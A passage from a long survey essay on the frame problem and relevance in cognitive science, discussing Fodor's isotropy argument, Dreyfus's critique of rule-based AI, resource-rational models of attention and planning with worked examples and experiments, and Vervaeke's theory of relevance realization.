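Fodor wrote of the available evidence, so the demand for all the evidence in the universe goes beyond what he asked for. But the argument does count against his claim that people actually bring everything they know to bear on a question. Steven Pinker makes a related reply in *So How Does the Mind Work*. He argues that Fodor credits ordinary common sense with what the scientific community has achieved over millennia, so the gap between human thinking and computer models may be an illusion. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* traces the problem to a norm of rationality that nobody could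 satisfy, and recommends replacing it with one that people could.

If minds only approximate isotropy, a computer could perhaps approximate it too. Dietrich and Fields propose a "promiscuous" search. Besides checking what is obviously relevant, the system would sometimes compare a hypothesis with beliefs that resemble it only slightly, for instance in their wording. They offer this only as a rough idea, but it would have helped Granny's host, because the recipe for osso buco and Granny's complaint about the butcher's both contain the word "veal".

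### Search engines and bookcases

Samuels's second reply concerned speed. Fodor seemed to assume that a system with access to a vast store of information must be slow, but web search engines have such access and are fast. According to Samuels, computation only has to be frugal, and heuristics can make it so by usually picking out a good part of what is relevant.

Fodor had argued in 2000, a few years before Samuels wrote, that a mind using heuristics would first have to decide which one suited the problem, and that this decision would raise the same difficulty again. Chow finds this unconvincing, because a few simple features of a problem might trigger a heuristic without any decision, or the heuristic might be built into the mind. Such a heuristic would sometimes misfire, but people also make mistakes.

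But Chow doesn't think Samuels has explained enough. The designers of a successful program have already worked out which information matters for which tasks, and have built the heuristics to fit. The program's success doesn't explain how they worked that out. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, makes a similar complaint about bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and memory settle for what is good enough. If a limit applies equally to everything, there is no reason to expect the facts it cuts off to be the irrelevant ones.

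Chow thinks people don't solve the epistemological problem. To be sure they had missed nothing relevant, they would have to go through everything they know, and they rarely try to do this outside fields such as science and philosophy. But missing nothing relevant is a stricter test than the one Chow began with, which was to consider *mostly* what is relevant. Chow agrees that people pass that easier test often enough for their success to need an explanation.

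Chow's explanation is that people's knowledge is well organized. Someone looking for *The Hound of the Baskervilles* among hundreds of books can go straight to Doyle if the shelves are ordered by author. If they are ordered by genre, *Pride and Prejudice* is a sign to move on, and *Murder on the Orient Express* is a sign that the book is close. If the books are in no order, no method will help much. Likewise, a heuristic can be both quick and successful only when it works on knowledge with the right structure. Chow suggests that this structure could be a network in which thinking of one thing activates others through connections of different strengths. Any item can in principle reach any other, so the network is isotropic, but some items are much easier to reach.

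This fits the case of Granny's host rather well. Thinking of Granny and dinner would activate the Italian restaurant and the kedgeree, while a single remark about veal would be too weakly connected to come to mind. But Chow admits that this is only a gesture toward a solution. An order that suits one question can be useless for the next. Someone who wants to understand Holmes's methods, for example, might also need a biography of Doyle or a book about real detectives, and these could be anywhere in the bookcase.

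Fodor's argument therefore doesn't show that central thinking can't be computation. It works only if people judge relevance by consulting everything they believe, and there is little reason to think they do. The replies to it leave the smaller but still difficult question of how knowledge comes to be organized so that useful facts come up even for questions nobody anticipated.

### The regress of contexts

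Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, looks back on four decades of dispute with AI researchers. In the 1960s, students from MIT's AI laboratory who came to his course on the philosopher Martin Heidegger would tell him that philosophers had had 2,000 years to understand intelligence and it was now AI's turn. Minsky, who headed the laboratory, thought a few million facts would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus thought the difficulty was knowing which facts were relevant in a given situation, rather than storing them.

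Minsky's answer was the "frame", which describes a typical situation, such as a birthday party, and lists the facts that normally matter there. Dennett had objected that such a system works well only when events go as expected, and that when something unusual happens it blunders on like an insect. Dreyfus objected that the program has to recognize that it is at a birthday party before it can use the right frame. If it needs a second frame to recognize this, it will need a third to choose the second, and so on.

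An earlier passage of his, which Wheeler quotes, gives an example. To identify two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognized a face. To recognize the face, it must pick out features such as the hair from the shadows and highlights. Those features are relevant only in some broader context, such as a scene in a home, where faces are likely. The program must also recognize that scene as social, or it might pay attention to the clouds instead of the people. If every context depends on a broader one in this way, recognition can never get started.

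Wheeler adds a related puzzle from Terence Horgan and John Tienson. A system can't determine whether a stored item is relevant until it has retrieved that item, but it should retrieve only relevant items.

A researcher in the older style of AI can reply that the regress must stop somewhere, since people do recognize faces, and can hope to find the rules with which it stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the counterargument that AI of that kind had succeeded only in settings such as chess, where the set of possibly relevant facts is fixed in advance. Chow's point about heuristics suggests another reply, that a few local cues might be enough to trigger the recognition of a situation, with no rule for interpreting them. The example of the face is now less convincing, because ordinary cameras find faces without first establishing whether they are at a party. They use detectors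 that engineers have trained on many pictures, rather than looking up a rule for each context.

That is still consistent with Dreyfus's argument against the idea that a program could start with meaningless data and use stored rules to work out what matters. Wheeler traces the regress to this idea. If the stored items have no context, each one needs another item to determine when it applies, and that item has the same need. The argument counts against relying on explicit rules at every level, but leaves open what could replace them.

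### Coping without rules of relevance

Dreyfus proposes that people mostly respond directly to what is relevant, through learned skill, rather than working out what is relevant. A teacher, for example, pays attention to the marks on the blackboard but ignores the marks on the desks and the chalk dust in the corners. If the room gets too warm, the windows stand out as something to open. The teacher takes for granted that writing on the board won't affect the windows, even if the words are "open windows". When something in the room changes, the teacher reacts only if similar changes have mattered before, and assumes everything else has stayed the same, except for whatever experience suggests checking.

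According to Dreyfus, the teacher has this knowledge through the way a classroom looks, not as a list of facts about classrooms. Dreyfus follows the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty in holding that experience changes how a place looks. A person who has learned the way around a city sees it differently and feels drawn to turn down certain streets. When a response turns out badly, the person learns to make finer distinctions between situations and responds better the next time.

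Wheeler identifies two ideas from Heidegger behind this proposal. One is that knowing *how* to do something doesn't reduce to knowing *that* certain things are true, so no collection of stored facts could amount to a skill. The other, which Heidegger called "thrownness", is that people always find themselves in a situation that already means something to them. They hear a motorcycle or a creaking wagon, and would need an artificial frame of mind to hear a pure noise. If meaning is there from the start, no rule has to add it later, so the regress never begins.

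However, Dennett's complaint about Hume seems to apply here too. The claim that people hear motorcycles and not noises may describe experience correctly, but it doesn't explain how a brain achieves this. Wheeler, who is sympathetic to Dreyfus, says much the same. He argues that for a cognitive scientist, the answer is radically incomplete until someone describes a mechanism that could make it true.

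In the 1980s Rodney Brooks built robots that constantly read their sensors and kept no internal description of the world, so they had no records that could go out of date. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi represented a block by its role in the action, for example as something to kick. Dreyfus welcomed both projects but thought that they avoided the frame problem without solving it. Brooks's robots responded to a few fixed features of their surroundings, and Agre had decided in advance everything that Pengi could treat as relevant, so neither system could learn that something new had become relevant.

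### Crickets and unfamiliar situations

Wheeler's favourite mechanism is the one a female cricket uses to find a mate by following the male's song. Barbara Webb built a robot that models it. The eardrum nearer to the sound vibrates more strongly, and the cricket moves toward that side. Two nerve cells lie between her ears and her legs, and their activity fades at a rate that matches the rhythm of the male's song, so a sound with the wrong rhythm doesn't have the proper effect on her movements.

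The cricket's mechanism works for only one kind of sound and fails to produce the right movement with any other, so she never has to sort the sounds around her into relevant and irrelevant ones. R2D1, by contrast, had to consider each implication before ignoring it. Wheeler concludes that special-purpose mechanisms like this one could explain how an animal or a person stays sensitive to what matters within a familiar context, and that people could acquire theirs by learning.

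Wheeler and Dreyfus disagree about whether such mechanisms may contain representations. Dreyfus thinks that any representation brings the frame problem back, because something must then determine which representations are relevant. Wheeler points to a robot built by Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues that heads for a light while avoiding obstacles. Each time it moves, it makes a temporary map of the directions to avoid and uses the map to choose its next movement. The map contains nothing about the shape or absolute position of the obstacles, so the robot has no large stock of facts to search. Salay also argues that the frame problem doesn't justify giving up representations. Dreyfus's critics seem to be right about this, because his regress arises for representations that need a further rule before they can guide action, and Franceschini's map doesn't need one.

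New situations pose a much greater difficulty. Wheeler concedes that no collection of special-purpose mechanisms, each suited to its own context, could explain how people adapt to an open-ended range of contexts. He looks for an answer in systems whose parts continually change how the other parts work. One example is the GasNet, a type of artificial neural network in which simulated gases spread and alter how the units respond. But researchers had used GasNets to control robots only in simple tasks, such as homing in on a target, and Wheeler admits that the evidence is far from decisive.

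Dreyfus relies on the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied how rabbits recognize smells. Freeman found that when an animal learns to respond to a new smell, the brain activity associated with all the other smells also shifts. Dreyfus takes this to suggest how each experience could change the significance of everything else, so that other situations are always ready to draw a person's attention. This might explain how brains keep a whole body of experience up to date, but it doesn't explain why the right situation from a person's past is the one that draws attention.

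One of Dreyfus's own examples, betting on horses, shows the gap. Bettors can usually consider only a horse's age, jockey, past performance and competition. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and sometimes that decides the race. Experienced bettors can see that such facts matter when they come across them. Dreyfus grants that this ability can look like magic, since anything might be relevant to anything else. He believes the mystery disappears once we understand that learning changes the brain so that people experience relevance directly.

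But in the classroom, the teacher responded to a change only if changes like it had mattered before. A bettor who has never heard of an allergic horse has no such experience to rely on. Perhaps the allergy is similar enough to other things that make a horse run badly, such as a cough. But a goldenrod allergy is also similar to countless things that don't matter, so the bettor would still have to notice the right similarity. Skilled coping convincingly explains how people ignore the chalk dust in a room they know well, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of how they recognize facts that matter for the first time.

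Dreyfus ends by raising a problem for the approach he favors. What stands out to people depends on their needs, their body size and ways of moving, their pleasures and pains, and their culture. A computer model of Freeman's brain dynamics would therefore need a detailed model of a body and motives much like ours before it could learn to act intelligently in our world. He thought nobody had a chance of building such a model.

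This requirement is easy to overstate. Webb's cricket has a body and needs that are nothing like ours, yet its small mechanism is sensitive to what matters for a cricket. It also isn't obvious that a program must feel heat to learn that people open windows when a room is too warm. But Dreyfus is right that facts are relevant only in relation to something at stake. R1's designers gave it a stake by making it need a battery, whereas nobody had to give the teacher in the warm classroom the goal of cooling down.

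## How people limit what they consider: models and experiments

Nobody has the time or memory to consider everything they know, so many cognitive scientists now ask what a mind should leave out. They call an account **resource-rational** if it weighs the benefits of thinking against the effort, so that a fact is worth considering only when it is likely to be useful enough to justify that effort. This partly answers Wheeler's complaint about bounded rationality, because the limit no longer applies equally to everything.

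But a theory of this kind might explain well how Granny's host should choose among twenty remembered remarks without explaining why the remark about veal wasn't among them. The main accounts differ in whether they explain how a mind finds the relevant items or just start from a list of candidates.

### Effects against effort

Sperber and Wilson define a piece of information as more relevant when it has greater cognitive effects, meaning the beliefs it leads a person to form or revise, and less relevant when it takes more effort to process.

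They illustrate this with a lottery whose prizes are $10, $500 and $1,000. The message "you have won $500" is more relevant to a ticket holder than "you have won one of the prizes", because it supports all the same conclusions and more. The same news could also come as a riddle in which exactly one of two statements is true: the ticket has not won $500, and the square root of 2207 is not 49. Since 49 squared is 2401, the second statement is true, so the first must be false and the ticket has won $500. The riddle has the same effects as the plain message but is less relevant because it takes more effort to understand.

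This definition also gives a reason to ignore Fodor's fridgeons, because nothing further follows from learning that a particle is one. But if food is in the fridge, it will keep longer and taste different, and both facts have further consequences.

The process starts with whatever a person perceives, together with everything in memory, and produces a revised set of beliefs. Nobody could try every combination of perceptions and memories to see which is most relevant. Sperber and Wilson propose that the mind starts with what is easiest to notice and remember, puts in more effort while the effects are increasing, and turns to something else when they tail off. This is also their answer to "Hamlet's problem". A person always has several lines of thought under way, and stops pursuing one when another seems more promising. They admit that such a rough method would abandon some ideas with great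 hidden potential.

Sperber and Wilson argue that the easiest thing to think of is relevant because evolution and learning have made it so. For example, people notice sudden noises more than constant ones, and the sight of a snake brings beliefs about snakes to mind. Chiappe and Kukla (1996), in *Context selection and the frame problem*, objected that this account of context selection presupposes an ability to recognize relevance. Sperber and Wilson replied that they had no theory of memory of their own, but that nearly all memory researchers assume that memory stores related things together. That seems a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves most of the search for relevant information to memory. If the remark about veal is hard to recall, the path of least effort won't lead to it.

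### Many searches at once

Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, object to the assumption that one central process has to search for what is relevant. In **global workspace theory**, which Baars developed as a theory of consciousness, the brain runs many specialized unconscious processes at the same time. These compete for access to a shared "workspace", and the winner's information is broadcast to all the others. In each round, the processes respond to the current content of the workspace and to input from the senses, and the winner supplies the content for the next round. Conscious thought is therefore a single sequence, although each step involves a great deal of parallel work.

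Shanahan and Baars give the example of an inkblot that looks like an elephant. A central process might have to check whether it was a face, then a butterfly, and so on down a long list. They suppose instead that a process sensitive to elephant shapes is always running and becomes active when such a shape appears, so no process has to check for a butterfly and rule it out. They call the design of Dennett's robot absurd because it works through its list of implications one at a time.

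They develop the idea furthest for analogy, which Fodor considered the clearest case of thinking that can draw on any kind of knowledge. A program called MAC/FAC, for "many are called, few are chosen", finds analogies in two stages. A quick, crude filter compares the present problem with every case in memory, and a slower procedure then examines the few cases that pass. If the hardware can run a separate matcher for every stored case in parallel, searching a large memory takes no longer than searching a small one.

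Shanahan and Baars cite brain-imaging evidence that supports the broadcasting part of the theory. When a written word is masked so that people don't consciously see it, only the visual areas for words respond. When they do consciously see it, large parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex also become active. But this doesn't show that the information that wins the competition is relevant. In a footnote, Shanahan and Baars suggest that each process could assign a value to its own relevance, and the process with the highest value could win.

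For the inkblot, this value could be how closely the blot resembles an elephant. It is much harder to see what would give a high value to Granny's remark about veal. MAC/FAC relies on resemblance, which would help once the host was thinking about veal. But many relevant facts hardly resemble the problem they bear on, and many irrelevant facts resemble it closely. Shanahan and Baars have a good answer to the worry that searching a large memory must be slow. Their architecture needs no short list of candidates, because everything in memory is a candidate. But they assume that each process can already determine its own relevance, so their conclusion that the architecture dissolves the frame problem is too strong.

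### Small causal models

Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, ask how much of their causal knowledge people should use for a given question. They picture this knowledge as a huge network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability attached to each link. The input is the whole network plus a question and some evidence. The output is a smaller network, which the person then uses to work out an answer. The best small network is the one that minimizes

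KL(P ‖ P\*) + c(P\*)

P is the full network's probabilities for the possible answers, and P\* is the small network's. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much information is lost by using P\* in place of P. The last term is a penalty for using the small network, for instance a fixed amount for each variable in it. A variable therefore belongs in the network only if leaving it out would increase the divergence by more than it reduces the penalty.

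Today's weather, for example, depends in principle on the weather of every earlier day. Icard and Goodman model air pressure as a chain of days and apply a penalty of 0.02 for each day included. With this penalty, the best model never covers more than three days, even when the pressure seldom changes.

Ignoring a relevant cause can even improve a decision. Suppose Mary is wearing cycling gloves, and someone wants to know whether she has her bicycle with her. She may be going cycling, or she may have lost her usual gloves. Each explanation has a 50% chance of being true, and either would make her wear the cycling gloves. She always takes her bicycle when she goes cycling. There is also a 5% chance of her wearing the gloves, or having the bicycle, for some other reason. A network with both explanations puts the probability of the bicycle at about 67%. A smaller network that omits the lost gloves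 puts it at about 96%, which is far too high.

But suppose the person imagines a single random case from the network and gives the outcome of that case as the answer. With the full network, this person says "bicycle" 67% of the time and is right in 0.67 × 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.33, or about 56%, of cases. With the small network, which overstates the probability of the more likely answer, the person says "bicycle" 96% of the time and is right in about 66% of cases.

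Psychologists had already found that people often overlook alternative causes when predicting an effect from a cause, but do so much less when working back from an effect to its cause. Icard and Goodman calculate that leaving out the alternative loses 0.357 units of information on average in prediction and at least 0.916 in working backward, so people seem to leave it out where it does less harm. However, the harm is smaller in prediction only if people estimate probabilities fairly exactly. For someone who imagines a single case, as in the example of Mary, leaving out the alternative does more harm in prediction. People also ignore alternatives when this makes their predictions badly wrong, so at best they seem to adjust to the type of question and not to each question.

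Icard and Goodman describe their analysis as taking a "god's eye" point of view. Calculating how much a smaller network loses requires the full network, and they leave open how a mind could pick the right smaller network without it. To do the calculation, Granny's host would need a network that already included Granny's opinion of veal and how it affects her enjoyment of dinner.

### Simplified pictures for planning

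Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, apply similar reasoning to plans, and they tested it on people. Their term for a simplified picture of a task is a **construal**. It includes some of the task's causes and effects, such as being blocked by a particular couch, and omits the rest. The input is the full task, and the output is a construal together with the best plan for it. Ho and colleagues define the value of a construal c as

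VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here π_c is the plan that would be best if the construal were complete and accurate. U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real world, where the person has to deal with all the furniture, including any the construal leaves out. C(c) is the number of causes and effects in the construal.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Granny's host has to carry the osso buco to the table. A couch blocks the direct path, and a footstool stands in a far corner. Going around the couch takes 8 steps. A host who leaves the couch out of the plan walks into it, turns back, and takes 14 steps in total. Each step adds a one-point penalty, and so does each object in the construal.

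| Objects in the construal | Steps actually taken | Cost of detail | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 0 | −14 |
| Couch | 8 | 1 | −9 |
| Footstool | 14 | 1 | −15 |
| Couch and footstool | 8 | 2 | −10 |

The best construal includes the couch and omits the footstool. If bumping into the couch added only half a step to the 8, the empty construal would have a value of −8.5, and ignoring the couch as well would be better.

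Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes on a screen. Each maze had a start, a goal, a fixed cross of walls in the middle and obstacles that varied. In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model gave each of the 84 obstacles a probability of being in a person's construal. The obstacles it put above 50% were mostly those people reported noticing, with an effect size of 0.52, which is conventionally large.

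To test whether people simply notice whatever is near their path, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best path but still important for choosing it. Afterwards, 78 people saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. The model predicted how often they were right and how confident they were.

Two other groups did no planning. In one, 88 people looked at the same patterns for as long as the planners had, while doing an unrelated task. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along the planners' routes. What these groups remembered didn't fully account for what the planners remembered, and the model explained part of the difference. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until a person moved the mouse over them, and people tended to uncover the ones the model predicted they would consider. Ho and colleagues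 also compared the model with ten other explanations, including distance from the path. The model was one of the two best single predictors on all nine measures.

This is good evidence that when people plan, they direct their attention much as they would if they had found the best simplification. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses the model in reverse to infer from people's behaviour which details they tend to overlook.

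But Ho and colleagues explicitly leave aside how people find a good construal. They calculated the model's predictions by trying every subset of the obstacles, which means 128 construals for seven obstacles and would mean more than a billion for thirty pieces of furniture.

In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) point out the paradox that finding the exact value of a construal requires considering the full scene, which is more work than including everything in the first place. The host can't fill in the table without knowing that the couch would add six steps, and learning that requires thinking about the couch.

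Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the construal while they plan. Their model starts with an almost empty picture of the scene. It simulates a move, checks the area just ahead, and adds any obstacle there before simulating the next move. It may later drop objects that haven't mattered for a while. On one of Ho's memory experiments, the new model's correlation with people's answers was 0.95, about the same as the 0.93 for value-guided construal. It did much better in the two experiments with hidden obstacles, where the correlations were 0.88 against 0.65 and 0.95 against 0.74. It also needed fewer objects on average, because it never checks for obstacles on routes it hasn't tried.

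Unlike value-guided construal, this model explains how a person finds the relevant objects. The person imagines a route, which leads to them. This works because objects in the mazes matter only when they are close to the route, and because the whole scene stays in view. The same method would have missed Granny's remark, which wasn't in view and wasn't on any route to the dinner table.

### Models built on demand

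In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) address how minds arrive at their small models. They observe that Icard and Goodman, like Ho and colleagues, say relatively little about this. In Wong and Collins's system, a language model finds the considerations. The system then reasons with them using a probabilistic program, which is code that specifies how likely various things are and how they affect one another.

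The input is a short story in ordinary language with questions about it, such as who will win a canoe race. The language model, Llama-3.1-70B, first translates the reported results and the questions into code. It then writes down background knowledge that might matter, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, sketches which factors depend on which, and uses this to write the full program. At several stages it produces multiple versions and scores them to decide which to keep. The finished program simulates many random tournaments, discards those that don't match the reported results, and uses the rest to estimate the probability of each possible answer.

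Wong and colleagues compared these answers with people's in three experiments. In the first, 78 people read stories that stated how factors such as strength and effort affect a match. In the second, 80 people read vaguer versions and had to fill in these connections themselves. In the third, 20 people invented details that would change their predictions, and another 20 judged the stories with those details added. One added detail was that an athlete had taken an energy drink, and the system wrote a program that multiplied the athlete's pulling strength by 1.3 after the drink. Another was that an athlete had pulled a shoulder muscle, and the system wrote a program that multiplied pulling strength by 0.7 in matches after the injury.

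The system's answers matched people's about as closely as two groups of people matched each other. They were generally closer to people's answers than those of the same language model working alone, whether it answered at once or reasoned in words first. This difference was largest in the experiment with invented details and almost absent for the biathlon. The language model alone seemed to adjust too much after unexpected results. One loss by a fast runner could be enough to reverse its estimate of who was faster. But people's answers varied a lot, so the comparison is fairly rough. Wong and colleagues expected newer reasoning models to do better, both alone and as part of the system.

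Nobody gave the system a list of variables, which is an advance on choosing among the parts of a finished network. But the stories mentioned the energy drink, so the system had to infer only its effect on a match. Wong and colleagues also gave it worked examples from the other sports, and it often misinterpreted injuries that affected only later matches until they showed it how to represent the order of events. The language model retrieves the relevant knowledge. Wong and colleagues suggest that people likewise draw on statistical patterns learned from experience and language, but don't explain how those patterns lead to the right knowledge.

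### Which options come to mind

Phillips and colleagues reviewed research and concluded that, by default, people consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable. Bad options may not seem possible at first. TheScienceBreaker's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible* summarizes studies in which people read about problems, such as a car breaking down on the way to the airport, and judged what the person in the story could do. Those who had only 1.5 seconds to answer tended to treat immoral actions as impossible.

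Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose a two-stage mechanism in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value representation*, the preprint of the nine-experiment study. People store a rough value for each action, based on how well it has gone in the past. When they face a decision, a few actions with high stored values come to mind. They then work out how good each of these would be in the present situation and choose among them.

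A simulation shows why this could be efficient. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action for the present situation takes 1 unit, and performing it takes 25. An agent that evaluates every action finds the best one but can perform it only once. An agent that relies entirely on stored values can act 41 times, though often badly. When the stored values were an imperfect guide to the present situation, the best strategy was to evaluate between 2 and 12 actions each time.

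In one experiment, people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, contained seeds or needed much chewing. They chose a dinner and then listed everything that had come to mind. Of the foods listed by the 185 people in the analysis, 66% were ones they generally liked more than average. Only 49% of the listed foods were better than average for someone with those restrictions, compared with 85% of the foods they chose. The restrictions had much less effect on which foods people thought of than on which ones they chose.

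How much people liked a food in general could still be related to how suitable it was, so other experiments used values that were plainly irrelevant. People first learned how many points each month was worth. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, for which May is the best answer. They knew the points no longer counted. Months that had been worth more were still slightly more likely to come to mind, though the months worth the least also had a slight advantage. Among the months that came to mind, the old points had no detectable effect on which one people chose.

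These experiments offer some of the most direct evidence of how people narrow their options before choosing. But the simulated agent started with a full list of 1,000 actions and could look up their stored values instantly, and in the experiments, the question gave people a category to search, such as dinners or months. Morris and colleagues also acknowledge that people search their memory in other ways, for example for foods that are dry or crispy. Stored value could explain why Granny's host thought of osso buco, a dish that has often been a success, but not how a remark about veal would come to mind, because a remark is not an action and has no record of past success.

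## Relevance realization: the theory of Vervaeke and colleagues

People in the dinner experiment knew that they were looking for a dinner, and each of Ho's mazes came with seven obstacles, so both tasks had already narrowed down what could be relevant. In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) argue that this is a problem throughout cognitive science, because the processes that researchers would naturally use to explain how people find what is relevant only work if people have already found it. John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, had been working on this problem since his 1997 doctoral thesis.

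### Explanations that go in a circle

Problem solving is the clearest case. The General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s, needed four things: a starting state, a goal, a set of moves and any restrictions on those moves. Chess has all four, but it also has more possible sequences of moves than there are atoms in the universe, so no player can check them all. Most problems are much less clearly defined. Riedl (2022), in *Rationality as Relevance Realization*, gives the example of taking notes during a lecture. The student has a blank page and a vague idea of what good notes are, and must work out which of the lecturer's sentences matter before there is a definite problem to solve.

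Categorization raises the same difficulty. Any two things are alike in countless ways, so anyone who groups things by similarity must first pick out the similarities that count. Osso buco and kedgeree are both dinners, but they also both weigh less than a piano. The difficulty arises in conversation too, because people leave most of what they mean unsaid. If Grandpa mentions that Granny is cross with the butcher, the host has to work out that this is a warning about veal. In the case of action, Dennett's robots failed because they couldn't tell which side effects were worth considering.

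In the Vervaeke Foundation talk *The Crossroads of Predictive Processing and Relevance Realization*, Vervaeke extends the argument to mental representation. An object has more properties than anyone could list, so a mind that represents it must select a few. He concludes that no theory of how minds use representations can explain this selection, and he makes the same argument about following rules and drawing inferences.

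This conclusion seems too strong. Webb's cricket responds to the right song without judging that it is relevant, because its selectivity evolved. A mind could also start with a few built-in selections, form simple representations from them, and use those to select better later. The circularity is vicious only if the first step requires the full ability to judge relevance. But the argument shows that an explanation must eventually reach a process that isn't itself a judgment of relevance, and the 2012 theory is an attempt to describe one.

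### The analogy with fitness

The theory doesn't define relevance. In *Relevance, Meaning and the Cognitive Science of Wisdom*, which applies the theory to wisdom, Vervaeke and Ferraro (2013) explain that a science needs classes whose members have enough in common to support generalizations. Things that happen on Tuesdays don't form such a class, and neither do relevant things, which also keep changing. Granny's remark about veal is relevant when the host plans to make osso buco, a veal dish, but not when they order pizza.

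Biologists face the same problem with fitness. Thick fur helps a fox in the Arctic but would harm it in the Sahara, and no trait makes a creature fit everywhere. So biologists have no general theory of which traits are fit, but they do have a theory of how creatures come to fit their environments. Offspring vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the cycle repeats. Vervaeke and his co-authors want a theory of this kind for relevance, one that would describe how things come to matter to somebody without specifying in advance what those things are.

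In this analogy, the loop between sensing and moving corresponds to reproduction. Turning your head changes what you see, which changes where you turn next. Some processes add variation to this loop, and others remove most of that variation. Vervaeke gives the example of someone listening to his lecture. One brain network makes the listener's mind wander, perhaps to lunch, and another drops all but a few of these stray thoughts and brings attention back to the lecture.

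In natural selection, though, biologists can count a creature's offspring without knowing beforehand which traits are fit. The theory of relevance realization needs an equally independent standard for which thoughts survive, or "relevant" will just mean "surviving". Vervaeke proposes an economic standard. In *Episode 30*, one of his recorded lectures, he calls the norms involved "logistical" rather than logical, and names efficiency and resiliency as the most important. A brain has limited energy, time and attention. According to Riedl, the theory is that the brain never calculates relevance, and that what is relevant emerges from how it balances its use of these resources.

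### Three trade-offs

The balancing works by **opponent processing**, in which two processes pull in opposite directions and correct each other. The body controls its arousal this way. The sympathetic nervous system prepares it for threats and opportunities, while the parasympathetic system calms it down, and both are constantly active. This lets a person sleep at night and run from a tiger, which a fixed, medium level of arousal wouldn't allow.

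**Cognitive scope** is how general a pattern someone draws from experience. Compression draws a general pattern, like a straight line fitted to a scatter of points. The line may not touch any of the points, but it gives a prediction for cases that nobody has measured. Vervaeke and his co-authors coined the word "particularization" for the opposite, which is staying close to the individual points. For Granny's host, compression produces the rule that Granny likes Italian food. The rule covers dishes she has never tried, but it also covers osso buco, which her remark about veal would have ruled out. Particularization keeps single items like that remark, but the remark is no help with lasagne. Vervaeke compares this to the difference between hands and tools. A hammer is much better than a hand at one job, but nobody would trade a hand for a hammer, because a hand can do many jobs.

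**Cognitive tempering** is about whether to exploit what you have or explore for something better. Suppose someone picking berries gets 10 from a bush in the first minute, then 8, 6, 4 and 2 in the next four. Each similar bush is two minutes' walk from the next. Picking for three minutes and then moving on yields 24 berries every five minutes, or 4.8 a minute. Leaving each bush after one minute yields only 3.3 a minute, and picking each one bare yields 4.3.

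A picker who doesn't know what the other bushes hold can't do this calculation. The theory replaces it with two simpler tendencies. Temporal-difference learning raises the value of an action when the result is better than expected and lowers it when the result is worse, which draws people back to what has worked. Inhibition of return makes people reluctant to go back to a place they have just searched, which pushes them to look elsewhere.

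**Cognitive prioritization** is about how to divide resources among several goals. A small bird feeding in the open has to look for seeds and also watch for hawks. While it is hungry, it may do best to spend most of its attention on seeds. After it has eaten, more seeds are worth less, so it can spend more attention on hawks. A moving shadow that it ignored while hungry now sends it into the hedge, because the change in its needs has made the shadow relevant. The bird can't know when a hawk will come, so any way it divides its attention could turn out to be wrong.

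The tension between efficiency and resiliency governs all three. Compressing, exploiting and concentrating on one goal use resources efficiently under current conditions. Particularizing, exploring and spreading resources across goals use more but help when conditions change. Riedl explains that neither side should win outright. Efficiency removes whatever isn't useful now, including things that might have been valuable later. A host who forgot every remark that had never affected a dinner couldn't recall the veal, but one who kept every remark might never find the right one.

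But it isn't obvious which side of the tension between efficiency and resilience a process belongs on. Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, sort many of the same trade-offs using four properties, which are performance, efficiency, robustness and flexibility. They treat the trade-off between exploring and exploiting as one between performance and efficiency, because exploring can find better options but takes time. They count a simple rule as more robust than a complicated one, because a curve that fits every data point is easily distorted by noise. That would put compression on the resilient side, whereas the 2012 theory puts it on the efficient side. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a straight line takes little memory to store and resists noise. If this tension is supposed to govern the other three, the theory needs to specify how to tell which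 side a process is on before observing what it does.

Vervaeke also makes a more general argument for opponent processing, based on the "no free lunch" theorem. Under this theorem, all methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so a heuristic that helps in some situations must do harm in others. He argues that two complementary heuristics can overcome this limit by correcting each other. But a rule for switching between two heuristics is also a method, so the theorem applies to it too. The pair can do better than other methods only if some kinds of problem are more common than others and the pair suits the common ones.

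### Insight problems

Vervaeke and Ferraro think an insight is a change, noticed by the person, in what they find relevant. Their best-known example is the nine-dot problem, in which the task is to connect nine dots, arranged in three rows of three to form a square, with four connected straight lines. Most people treat the edge of the square as a boundary, although the instructions don't mention one, and the problem can't be solved without going outside the square.

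In one solution, the first line starts at the top left dot and runs along the top row to a point one space beyond the last dot. The second line goes diagonally down to the left, through the middle dot of the right-hand column and the middle dot of the bottom row, and ends one space below the left-hand column. The third goes straight up that column to the starting dot. The last goes diagonally through the centre dot to the bottom right dot.

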